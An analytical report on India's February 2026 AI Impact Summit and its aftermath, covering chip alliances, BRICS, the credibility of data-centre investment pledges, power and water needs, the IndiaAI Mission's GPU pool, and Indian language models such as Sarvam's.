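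Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. Görgen calls India the twelfth member, while The Asia Group describes a nine-nation alliance. The totals may differ because some counts include the United States, India or countries that took part in meetings before signing. On 20 February, the day before it published the declaration, India joined and also signed a separate partnership with Washington that covers business-friendly regulation, energy, chips and investment.

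Görgen reads India's entry as alignment with the United States. In his view, almost 90 countries signed principles about AI for all, while a small group made the agreement that will determine who gets advanced chips. He cites a promised "concierge service" through which American diplomats would help partner countries buy the chips. Brazil is not in the group, but Görgen accepts that this may not hurt it in the short term, since members are expected to align their export and security policies with Washington's.

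The Asia Group thinks India is hedging, and cites its separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia. India's minerals agreement with Brazil, signed a day after India joined Pax Silica, also supports this view, as does Modi's decision to host both Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in September. The United Arab Emirates, another BRICS member, had joined Pax Silica in January, so India is not the only country in both groups.

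Hedging is the better description of India's foreign policy as a whole, but it is much less convincing for advanced chips, because American companies design most of the best ones and India has few good alternatives. India's motive matters little for Brazil's purposes, because either way the Global South's most populous country had negotiated its own access to chips, which made a joint approach to suppliers less likely.

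### Africa's limited part, and China's

African countries had some influence on the preparations, since Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria each co-chaired a working group. They were less visible in the leaders' plenary, where the only African speakers in Digital Watch's record came from Mauritius and Seychelles, two island states with about 1.4 million people between them. Few African governments endorsed the declaration, and South Africa, a BRICS member, did not.

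In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*, the South African research group Research ICT Africa welcomes the wider participation but finds the declaration's commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It considers the lack of any new coalition among middle powers a missed opportunity. It compares New Delhi with the Paris summit, which produced a coalition on sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 11 governments.

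Some of the article's details are unreliable. Its percentages for signatories, 75% from the Global South and 35% from the Global North, add up to 110%, and its claim that they committed to adopting formal frameworks is wrong. But its main criticism is sound. The closest thing to a new coalition was the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which was founded by research institutions rather than governments.

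Research ICT Africa's priorities overlap with Lula's. It wants protection against AI-enabled hatred, discrimination and interference in elections. It also wants local-language broadcasters and community archives to share data while keeping control of it, so that developers can build better African language models. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* quotes Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance as saying, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down." She also asked whose account of its speed people were listening to. These views could have formed part of a joint programme with Brazil, but they came from researchers and campaigners who had no seat in the negotiations.

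China had a small presence for a country with so many leading AI developers. A vice-minister led its delegation, and it had no national pavilion. The Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, the second day of the summit, and China's long public holiday around that date probably kept many company heads and researchers at home. The holiday explains the delegation's low rank less well, because governments can send ministers abroad during a holiday if they think a meeting is important enough. There is no evidence that India chose the date to keep China away.

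A senior Chinese leader might have helped Brazil, since China also supports a role for the UN. But China was promoting its own AI organisation too, and it is unclear whether it would have put much effort into a sentence in India's declaration.

### What India did as BRICS chair

India took over the BRICS chair from Brazil in January 2026. Asked about the group's plans, Lula told reporters that "the agenda is set by India". The chair gave India a second chance to take up the Rio statement, in a group that does not include the United States.

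The BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May but could not agree on a joint statement because of differences over the war involving Iran, so India issued a chair's statement instead. According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, the statement presented AI as a source of growth and called for international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. This language was close to that of the February summit.

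On 12 September the leaders unanimously adopted a declaration of 140 paragraphs. They endorsed continued cooperation on AI, quantum technology, research networks and digital public infrastructure (shared systems for services such as payments and identity). They also welcomed a network of start-up incubators and agreed to consider an innovation fund. Another proposal, for a repository of digital public infrastructure that members could copy, closely resembled the collections of AI projects and tools that India had promoted in February.

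These are largely India's terms. The Rio leaders had issued a separate statement on AI governance and the role of the UN. In New Delhi, AI was one of dozens of subjects, and the practical measures were about building and sharing technology. It is less clear whether the members renewed the Rio call for UN leadership on AI. They supported UN reform and a greater voice for developing countries in international institutions, so most of them would have had little reason to object to renewing it.

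China will chair BRICS in 2027 and will then have its own AI organisation to promote. Brazil has spoken well of the proposed organisation, and may have to decide how far it can support a Chinese-led body while insisting that nothing can replace the UN.

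## How much money was pledged, and how much of it is real?

By the end of the summit, the Indian government counted more than $250 billion in promised investment, mostly for data centres and the power they need. But the two largest promises run for seven to ten years, and several foreign companies had already made theirs in 2025. If the companies spent the money evenly, the five largest plans for India would bring in about $80 billion in two years, far less than the $200 billion that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, forecast. By early December 2026, construction had begun on two of the largest sites, in Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar, but most of the promised capacity was still only planned. There was no sign that any company had cancelled a large pledge.

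### What the companies announced

Two Indian conglomerates promised most of the money. On 19 February Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, said that Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio, would invest 10 lakh crore rupees (about $110 billion) over seven years, according to the text of his speech in FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026). Two days earlier the Adani Group, whose businesses include ports, airports and power, had promised $100 billion by 2035 in a filing to the Indian stock exchanges, *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Adani Enterprises, 2026). Most of the large American pledges were older, according to Roy's Associated Press report, *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (2026).

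| Investor | Sum and period | Purpose | New at the summit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion over seven years | Data centres, green power and smaller computing sites close to users | The sum was new, but building at Jamnagar had already begun |
| Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | Data centres powered by renewable energy | The sum was new, but it builds on earlier deals with Google and Microsoft |
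| Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030, across the Global South | In India, cloud and AI infrastructure | Partly; it had promised India $17.5 billion over four years in December 2025 |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030 | Expanding its business in India, with a focus on AI | No |
| Google | $15 billion over five years | An AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port in Andhra Pradesh | No; announced in October 2025 |
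| OpenAI and Tata | No sum reported | OpenAI will be the first customer of a data centre unit at TCS, Tata's IT company | Yes |
| Blackstone and others | $600 million | Shares in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud start-up | Yes |
| General Catalyst | $5 billion over five years | Venture capital | Yes |
| Lightspeed | $10 billion, no period reported | Venture capital | Unclear |

Sundar Pichai presented Google's hub again in New Delhi, but it was an old pledge. The new sums that Fortune reports from Google that week were two funds of $30 million each, one for AI in government and one for AI in science. Lightspeed's $10 billion is also doubtful as a pledge to India. The American venture firm had raised more than $9 billion for its funds worldwide in December 2025, so it may be free to invest the $10 billion anywhere.

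Adani's filing says the plan is "anchored by" partnerships with Google in Visakhapatnam and with Microsoft in Hyderabad and Pune, so adding up the companies' pledges may count some of the same buildings twice. It also forecasts that the $100 billion will "catalyse" another $150 billion in areas such as server manufacturing and cloud services. The resulting $250 billion is different from the government's total of the same size. The filing also describes an "existing" 2-gigawatt (GW) data centre platform, but all the data centres in India had a capacity of only 1.57 GW in August 2026, so much of that platform must have been planned rather than running.

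### Where the headline totals came from

Vaishnaw gave two totals within four days. On 17 February he told the Associated Press that India hoped for as much as $200 billion for data centres over the next few years. In the version the Press Information Bureau published, more than $200 billion was "likely to flow" into Indian AI over the next two years. That forecast covered every layer of the industry, including applications, according to Outlook Business's *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers*.

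On the 20th the minister reported pledges of over $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion in venture capital and deep tech (young companies built on advanced science or engineering). The infrastructure figure covers data centres, computing capacity, connectivity and power systems (Deccan Chronicle, *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit*, 2026). He said the number was "growing each day" (Reuters, *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India*, 2026).

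The $250 billion total is not simply an update of the $200 billion forecast, because it adds up promises with different deadlines, while the forecast covered money arriving within a set time. Vaishnaw made the forecast two days before Ambani promised $110 billion, yet the published total then rose by only about $50 billion. Either the government already knew what Reliance would announce, or it was working from two different lists.

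No public breakdown of the $250 billion has come to light. The pledges to India from Reliance, Adani, Amazon, Microsoft and Google add up to $277.5 billion, or only about $200 billion without the money that Reliance and Adani plan to spend after 2030. So the government probably counted the two conglomerates' plans in full. It probably also counted some pledges from 2025, since Roy reports that the Google, Microsoft and Amazon plans were part of the $200 billion.

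By July the government's forecast no longer had a two-year deadline. ChinaTechNews.com's *Here’s how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* (2026), which summarises a report by the research firm Rubix Data Sciences, says the government expected up to $200 billion "over the coming years". It also gives the IT ministry's estimate of investments announced in the sector, about $90 billion. That estimate may predate the summit or leave out plans that had no site yet, but it is still much lower than the figure the IT minister gave in February.

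### What the pledges come to each year

The table below spreads each pledge evenly over its period, ten years for Adani's and five for Amazon's. It leaves out Microsoft's pledges for other countries.

| Investor | Total for India | Per year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion | $15.7 billion | $31 billion |
| Adani | $100 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Amazon | $35 billion | $7 billion | $14 billion |
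| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $9 billion |
| Google | $15 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| All five | $277.5 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |

Reliance and Adani would spend about $51 billion in two years, a quarter of Vaishnaw's forecast. Everyone in the table and the venture funds would together spend only about $100 billion, even if the funds invested their whole $20 billion in the same two years. Other companies could in principle supply the rest, but they would have to spend as much again. Data centre projects also tend to cost less in their early years, because a company buys land and arranges power long before it pays for the chips.

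The sums are small by American standards. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is about $740 billion, against $26 billion a year for Reliance and Adani. Amazon spends Reliance's yearly amount in less than a month. (The American figures are worldwide and include some things other than AI, such as warehouses.)

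By Indian standards, though, the pledges are huge. Rubix puts all investment in Indian data centres from 2020 to 2024 at $13–15 billion, or less than $3 billion a year. The five companies in the table would spend more than 13 times as much each year. Even if only a third of their money arrived on time, annual investment would still be more than four times the 2020–24 average.

A third is not an overly pessimistic assumption. In *India's AI moment now faces its real test*, Mainkar compares the summit with Vibrant Gujarat, the investor meetings that Modi started in 2003 as chief minister of the state of Gujarat. Companies there signed thousands of memoranda of understanding, or statements of intent. The state's top civil servant said before the 2022 meeting that about 70% of them are eventually carried out. An opposition politician, citing official data, said in 2017 that companies had promised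 84.55 lakh crore rupees between 2003 and 2015, but that approved investment over 33 years came to only 9.51 lakh crore, or 11% of that amount. The politician had a motive to choose unflattering numbers, and the official's 70% seems to count agreements rather than money, so it could be high even if a few of the largest projects failed.

Mainkar also points out that India received only about $50 billion of foreign direct investment in the 2025 financial year. This comparison is weaker than it seems because Reliance and Adani are Indian companies, so much of their spending would not count as foreign investment.

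The venture capital total deserves the most doubt. Vaishnaw put it at about $17 billion earlier in the week, according to Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*. As an example of investors' confidence, the article cites a summit contest in which venture firms backed five start-ups with 160 crore rupees, or roughly $17 million, a thousandth of the total. Anirudh Suri of the India Internet Fund said during the summit that money for Indian AI founders had not arrived on a scale that matched the rhetoric, Mainkar reports. The government separately set aside $1.1 billion for a state-backed venture fund, which suggests it didn't expect private investors to provide enough money on their own.

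### What India offered investors

The 2026–27 budget, presented two weeks before the summit, gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers abroad from data centres in India. Developers can also get long-term loans on favourable terms, according to Prokerala's *India among frontrunners in global race for AI data centres* (2026). A data centre building lasts for decades, so a company choosing between India and, say, Malaysia considers the tax rules in the 2040s as well as today's rate.

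The tax holiday mainly benefits exports of computing. Sales to Indian customers have to go through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as normal. This is a sensible way to attract foreign capital, but it does not make computing cheaper for an Indian start-up or hospital. The GPUs that the government funds and rents out at a subsidised rate matter more to them. Adani promised to reserve "a significant portion" of its GPU capacity for Indian start-ups and researchers, but did not give a percentage or a price.

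Investors had other reasons to come. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only 3–4% of its data centre capacity, according to Rubix. Coastal cities such as Mumbai, Chennai and Visakhapatnam are close to undersea internet cables. Mainkar quotes Udith Sikand, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal, who told CNBC that the incentives were "headline-grabbing sops" and that India was not dealing with the difficulties of doing business there. The tax holiday does nothing about slow land purchases or an unreliable local grid, and either can delay a data centre by years.

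### Is there enough power and water?

The government expects data centre capacity to grow from 1.57 GW in August 2026 to nearly 8 GW by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports AdaniConneX Seeks About $1.5 Billion for Data-Center Growth* (2026). That would take about 1.5 GW of new capacity a year, four times the 387 MW that Rubix says India added in 2025.

Running 8 GW of data centres all year would take about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly 4% of what India now generates. The country as a whole could probably supply that. Supplying a single site is harder, because a 1 GW campus adds the demand of a large city at one point on the grid. Data centres also run at night, when solar panels produce nothing. Adani has more than 10 GW of renewable capacity working at Khavda in Gujarat, but Google's hub is on the opposite coast and would need long transmission lines or its own batteries.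 Andhra Pradesh plans six nuclear plants of 1.2 GW each. These are unlikely to be ready when the hub opens in 2028, since nuclear plants usually take much longer to build.

Two estimates of data centre water use circulate widely in India. One is that a data centre uses about 25.5 million litres a year for each megawatt of capacity, and the other is that the industry used 150 billion litres in 2025. They cannot both describe the same thing, because at the first rate 1.5 GW of capacity would use about 38 billion litres a year, a quarter of the second figure.

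The smaller estimate is more consistent with basic physics. Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and evaporating a litre of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A 1 MW data centre running at full power all year would therefore have to evaporate about 13 million litres. The common estimate is twice that, which is plausible for a water-intensive cooling system because cooling towers also drain off water to prevent salt build-up. The 150-billion-litre figure implies 100 million litres per megawatt, which is far too much for cooling alone. It may include the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

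The local water supply matters more than national totals. Google chose air cooling for Visakhapatnam because its own assessment found pressure on the local watershed, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026), an AFP interview with Alexander Smith, Google's head of infrastructure and energy for the region. Air cooling saves water on site but generally uses more electricity, especially in a hot climate. Google says it pays for the grid upgrades it needs but does not publish power figures for individual sites.

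Smith said independent environmental assessments take place 12 to 24 months before a project begins. Activists in Andhra Pradesh want a halt to new data centres until independent assessments are published. Indian rules do not require a comprehensive assessment, so Google could settle part of this argument most quickly by publishing its own.

### What had been built by December 2026

Google's hub had made the most visible progress of the foreign projects. The company broke ground in April and aimed to open the first phase by the end of 2028 and finish the rest within five years, according to *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh, 2026), a Japanese summary of an interview with Smith. In October excavators were clearing forest and farmland on the 600-acre site, according to *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. One farmer, Chandala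 Sadamma, received more than $82,000 for two acres of mango and cashew trees, but said the company had taken the land "without showing any respect". Other residents feared the hub would bring too few jobs.

On 1 December Google and the state government expanded the plan. Google will assemble complete racks of AI hardware in Visakhapatnam and work with a developer on a logistics centre, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). It will also pay for battery storage on the local grid, and it had already agreed to fund the hub's transmission lines. These commitments make it unlikely that Google was looking for a way out of the project.

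Reliance set itself the earliest deadline. In February Ambani said more than 120 MW at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, would come online in the second half of 2026. In June his son Akash told shareholders the company expected to commission the first 120 MW by the end of the year, according to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). No report of the opening had appeared by early December, a few weeks before the deadline.

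In June, Reliance also agreed to build a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar within two years and lease capacity in it to Meta, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). It will use renewable power and be cooled with desalinated seawater. A signed lease is better evidence of real investment than a pledge, because the builder knows who will pay and can borrow against the rent. But the data centre will serve Meta's global business, which differs from the "sovereign compute" that Ambani promised in New Delhi. Together the two projects come to 288 MW, well short of the "multi-gigawatt" site in his speech.

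Reliance could probably afford its plan, but not comfortably. The pledge works out at about 1.43 lakh crore rupees a year. In the quarter to September 2026, Reliance made a net profit of 25,548 crore rupees, and a record 56,616 crore before interest, tax and depreciation, according to Prokerala's *Reliance Industries Q2 profit jumps 22 pc on strong O2C, Jio performance* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in about 2.26 lakh crore before those deductions, and the AI plan would take more than 60% of that. The quarter was also unusually good, because disruption in world energy markets had raised oil-refining profits. Reliance will presumably need outside money, and investors looked willing to provide some. Jio Platforms listed its shares in 2026 in an offering that its managing director said had broken records, according to Business Standard's *Jio Platforms Q2 profit rises 13.7% to ₹8,387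 crore, revenue up 11.4%* (2026).

Adani's progress was mostly in approvals and negotiations. In September one of its companies won approval for a 1.04 trillion rupee (about $11 billion) data centre park in the eastern state of Odisha, according to Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026). In early November AdaniConneX, the group's data centre joint venture, was discussing about $1.5 billion of offshore financing, EconoTimes reported, citing Bloomberg.

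Adani Enterprises plans to invest 35,000 to 40,000 crore rupees (about $4 billion) a year for the next two years, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Adani Group* (2026). That has to cover airports and a plastics complex as well as 1.2 GW of data centres, while the $100 billion pledge alone would need an average of $10 billion a year. The group's total spending could be much higher, because AdaniConneX may borrow and spend separately and other Adani companies build the power plants. Even so, Adani would probably have to spend most of the pledged money in the 2030s.

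Companies kept making pledges after the summit. Amazon added $13 billion, bringing its total for India to $48 billion, according to Prokerala's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026). In June, Mehta (2026) reported in *AirTrunk to invest Rs 3 lakh crore in India's cloud, AI segment* that the Australian data centre company had announced plans to spend about $30 billion on 5 GW of capacity. That is $6 billion per gigawatt, against $15 billion for Google's hub. The gap probably comes from what each sum covers, since a company like AirTrunk usually provides the building, power and cooling while its customers bring the servers. Adding such pledges together therefore combines different kinds of spending. It is unclear how far OpenAI's arrangement with Tata, the Neysa investment or Microsoft's Indian plans had progressed by December.

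### The fall in AI shares

The main American index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the fall had delayed or ended an Indian project, but it was too soon to tell. Jio had listed its shares before the worst day of the fall, 5 November, and news of AdaniConneX's financing talks came out on 3 November. If AdaniConneX gets the loan, the terms will be an early test of whether lenders have become more cautious.

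Google's hub is fairly safe from the fall because, at about $3 billion a year, it costs less than 2% of what Alphabet planned to invest worldwide in 2026, so cancelling it would save little. Companies that build data centres for others, such as Adani and AirTrunk, are more exposed. They need tenants, and most of the largest possible tenants are the same few American companies whose AI spending had begun to worry investors.

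## Which Indian computing capacity and models were shown, and how good are they?

At the summit, India presented a public pool of more than 38,000 GPUs and new language, speech and video models, several of them built with government support. The pool is large enough to train useful models, but an official said in October that Indian demand was too low. The government was also on course to fall far short of its target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. The models are probably well behind the best American and Chinese ones at general tasks. They have a better chance of competing in Indian languages and speech, and in government work that officials do not want to entrust to foreign systems.

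### How the IndiaAI Mission pays for computing

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years. Mainkar converts this to about $1.25 billion, but the rupee has since fallen, so it is now worth closer to $1.1 billion. Compute subsidies take more than 40% of the budget, according to Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank (cited in Sahdev, 2026, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*). The rest covers models, datasets, applications, skills, start-up finance and safety.

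Companies bid to supply GPUs at an hourly price, and the lowest bid for each type of chip becomes the reference rate. Start-ups, universities and other users then apply for time, and the government, which does not own most of the GPUs, pays part of the bill. Fourteen companies had won places as suppliers by October 2026, including Jio, Tata Communications and the data centre company Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). After three rounds of bidding, the lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees per GPU hour, and about 140 for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train large models.

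Users pay a subsidised rate, which in July 2025 averaged about 65 rupees an hour and was 92 for an H100, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The government therefore covers roughly a third of the price of an H100 hour. Republic World (2026) puts the 65-rupee rate at nearly a third of the global average, but the 65-rupee average includes weaker chips such as Intel's Gaudi 2. The H100 rate, about a dollar an hour, is more relevant to anyone training a large model and is still cheap.

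In a separate competition, the government chose 12 model builders in two phases from more than 500 applicants, according to the Press Information Bureau. They include the start-ups Sarvam, Soket and Gnani, the IT company Tech Mahindra, and BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay. By August 2026 the government was backing 20 of their models. Twelve are large multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of content, such as text and images, and eight are small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

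The state was also to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. A funding round valued the company at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

### How many GPUs are there?

| Date | GPUs | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 34,381 | The IT minister, in parliament |
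| February 2026 | More than 38,000 | Government statements before and during the summit |
| 25 March 2026 | 38,231 | A junior IT minister, in parliament |
| November 2026 | "More than 38 thousand" | The government's Digital India website |
| End of 2026 | 100,000 | Target |

The latest exact count is the March figure from Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The Digital India site was last updated on 5 November, but its sentence about GPUs may be older, so the pool could have grown since March.

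On 17 February Vaishnaw said that India would add 20,000 GPUs. Republic World reported that this would happen "in a week", while The Asia Group described a purchase that would double national AI compute within six months. "In a week" may have referred to placing the order. The addition would raise the number of GPUs by only about half, so compute would double only if the new chips were considerably faster than the existing ones.

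In October, eight months after Vaishnaw's announcement, officials said a bidding round for 10,000 GPUs was still under way. It is unclear whether these were part of the promised 20,000. Even if all 10,000 arrived by the new year, they would bring the March total to about 48,000, less than half the target Singh and colleagues report for the end of 2026.

The government counts GPUs as "onboarded", which may not mean they are running. In June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Many of the rest have presumably been installed since.

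A shortage of users may now be a bigger problem than a shortage of chips. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. Figures given to parliament in August support this, showing that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, which 38,231 GPUs could supply in about ten days. That total may leave out the largest users, since in 2025 the government promised Sarvam alone 4,096 H100s for six months, or nearly 18 million hours. Even with Sarvam's hours added, the approved work would keep the GPUs busy for only about a month.

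In response, the government is letting suppliers sell spare GPU time to customers abroad at commercial rates. In the new round, it will also buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it as applications arrive. That purchase gives suppliers a predictable income but moves the risk of idle chips to the taxpayer. Buying all the hours on 10,000 GPUs for five years would cost about 5,000 crore rupees at the average bid, nearly half the Mission's budget. The government therefore probably plans to guarantee only some of those hours, or to use money from "AI Mission 2.0", a successor programme previewed at the summit.

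### The models launched that week

| Developer | Model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters | Text and reasoning; the larger one covers 22 Indian languages |
| BharatGen | Param2, with 17 billion parameters | Multimodal, in 22 Indian languages |
| Gnani | A speech model | Speech recognition or speech-to-speech, depending on the source |
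| Cohere Labs (Canada) | Small open-weight models | More than 70 languages, on local devices |

Sarvam also presented a chatbot called Indus, speech models and a pair of smart glasses. Most of the other government-backed models came later or are still in development. Soket has released a model called EKA-1, ZenteiQ has released two small ones, and a video generator called Varya is out, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Five other developers expected to release models over the next 12 to 15 months. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government announced another family, Chariot-1, on 26 November. The name of its developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, does not appear on the February list of 12 companies, so the government may have added the company later,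 or it may be one of the 12 under a new name.

Sarvam's two models use a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token, which is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A model with 105 billion parameters that used only 10 billion for each token would need about a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size, so each answer would cost less and arrive faster.

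The computer must still hold every expert in memory, because the router may pick any of them at any moment. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 105-billion-parameter model takes up 210 gigabytes, which needs at least three H100s. The 30-billion model fits on one, which makes it much easier for a hospital or a state government to run on its own machine.

Indian developers can also cut costs through the way their models split up text. A model's tokeniser gives each common sequence of characters in its training text a single token. If that text was mostly English, the tokeniser will have a token for "hello" but may break the Hindi greeting "namaste", written in Devanagari script, into many pieces. In the worst case it uses one token per byte, or 18 tokens for the word's six characters. A Hindi speaker would then pay more for the same answer, because companies charge by the token, and would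 also wait longer for it and fit less text into the model's memory.

Tokeniser efficiency was a better argument for Indian models a few years ago. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it gave an example sentence in Hindi that took 31 tokens, down from 90 with its older tokeniser. The English version took 24. Hindi therefore still needed about 30% more tokens than English, but it had previously needed more than three times as many. The gap can be much wider for languages with less digital text, where a tokeniser built in India could still help.

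### What the pool could train

A common rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train a model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppliers in the first bidding round offered 12,896 H100s. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, all of them together could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it released in 2024.

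In practice, the GPUs in the pool could not all work on one training run. They belong to ten companies, and a run needs its GPUs on one very fast network because they exchange results constantly. The largest single cluster therefore limits the size of a training run, and it must be far smaller than the whole pool. The American company xAI was already running 100,000 GPUs at one site in 2024.

The pool is much better suited to models of Sarvam's kind. Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a fiftieth of the computing used for Meta's 2024 model. A thousand H100s could do that in three weeks, at a subsidised cost of about 4.6 crore rupees, or half a million dollars. Experiments, failed runs, data and staff would cost a good deal more, but India could easily afford such a project.

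### How good are they?

The most prominent official claim about quality is hard to interpret. An official told Business Standard in November that some domestic models had reached "up to 80 per cent of the capacity" of leading frontier models, but did not name a model, a test or a rival. A model that scored 76% on an easy test where the best model scores 95% would justify the claim, yet it might solve almost none of the problems in a test hard enough to separate the leading systems. The list of models that the government gave parliament in August, as reported by ANI, contains no test scores.

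Models of this size are trained with little computing, which suggests a wide gap on general tasks such as programming, mathematics and long independent work. Better data and training methods can close some of that gap, as several Chinese labs have shown, but those labs also train larger models. It is unclear exactly how far behind the Indian models are.

The clearest hint came from Sarvam's launch in November of Token Factory, a service that lets developers use several companies' models through one interface, on computers in India. The models include Chinese ones, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Sarvam probably wouldn't risk public anger by offering rivals' models unless some customers preferred them to its own. Customers may just want a choice, or a model for one special purpose, but Sarvam's decision to offer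 them is still better evidence than the official's percentage.

A model that is weak at advanced mathematics could still be the best at Indian-language tasks, such as understanding a farmer who mixes Bhojpuri and Hindi on a poor phone line. A convincing test of this would use recordings or questions from real Indian users, include the best foreign models and be run by someone other than the developer. Foreign companies also compete in Indian languages, as Cohere's launch at the same summit shows.

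### What is open, and who uses it?

Developers keep the rights to their models, so each decides how much to release. Sarvam published the weights of both its language models in March 2026. The Mission also runs AIKosh, a website for sharing datasets and models. In February it hosted 273 models. The Press Information Bureau counted 7,541 datasets on the site that month, while the Government of India counted more than 9,500. By December 2025 AIKosh had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or only about three for each item.

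There is little evidence of large-scale use. The government told parliament in August that public institutions had deployed 20 AI solutions, but these came from hackathons and innovation challenges, and it is unclear whether any run on the new Indian models. The Asia Group lists Sarvam's partnerships with Qualcomm, Bosch and the phone maker HMD to put its models on devices. By contrast, Mainkar reports that Sam Altman said ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India.

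The government could become the largest customer for Indian models. Officials told Business Standard that critical departments might have to avoid foreign frontier models completely, and that the government had asked the defence sector to review how it could use the Mission's models. A guaranteed buyer would give Indian developers income and practical experience. But soldiers and engineers could end up with weaker tools, especially if the government chose models by nationality without testing them on the job.

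### Should India train its own models?

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned in November that dependence on foreign models could make India a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The practical version of this argument concerns control. A foreign company can raise its prices, withdraw a service or come under orders from its own government. People who have trained a model from scratch also know what went into it and how to build the next one. Sarvam trains its models this way in India and presents local adaptation as part of the product, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*

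The alternative is to download a good open-weight model and adapt it with Indian data. This usually costs far less than training from scratch and starts from a stronger base. India could keep using its copy, and its users' data need not leave the country. But the adapted model may keep the original's hidden flaws or its developer's political bias, and India would still depend on that developer for better versions. A ministry might reasonably accept these risks for translating farm advice but not for planning air defence.

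Token Factory takes this second route, and Sarvam launched it in the same week as Raghavan's warning. Critics saw a contradiction, particularly since Sarvam is "the poster child" for India's AI effort, as Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) puts it. Sarvam replied, "We haven't changed our motto," as quoted in Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026). The government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and Sarvam said the service ran on privately funded GPUs, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

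That answers the charge of misuse, though subsidised training frees private money for other things. The service is also less contradictory than it looked, because running a Chinese model in India gives the user more control than renting an American one over the internet, and the income could help pay for Sarvam's own research. The risk is that Sarvam finds it easier to sell other companies' models and gradually stops building its own.

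In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame government policy more than the company. They argue that India has backed selected firms without building the industry around them, and that the number of firms supported or GPUs allotted is a poor measure of success. The low demand for the GPU pool supports their view, because cheap computing is of little use to a start-up without customers, data or engineers.

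Sahdev, a columnist in The Pioneer, would move money from chips to language data. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and that a GPU is nearly worthless after about eight years, whereas nobody else has a strong reason to record India's hundreds of languages. His argument about priorities is persuasive, but he overlooks that when he wrote, the government was paying for hours as people used them, so the suppliers bore most of the loss as their chips aged. The five-year purchases in the new round strengthen his criticism, because the government may now pay today's prices for chips that will be out of date by 2031.

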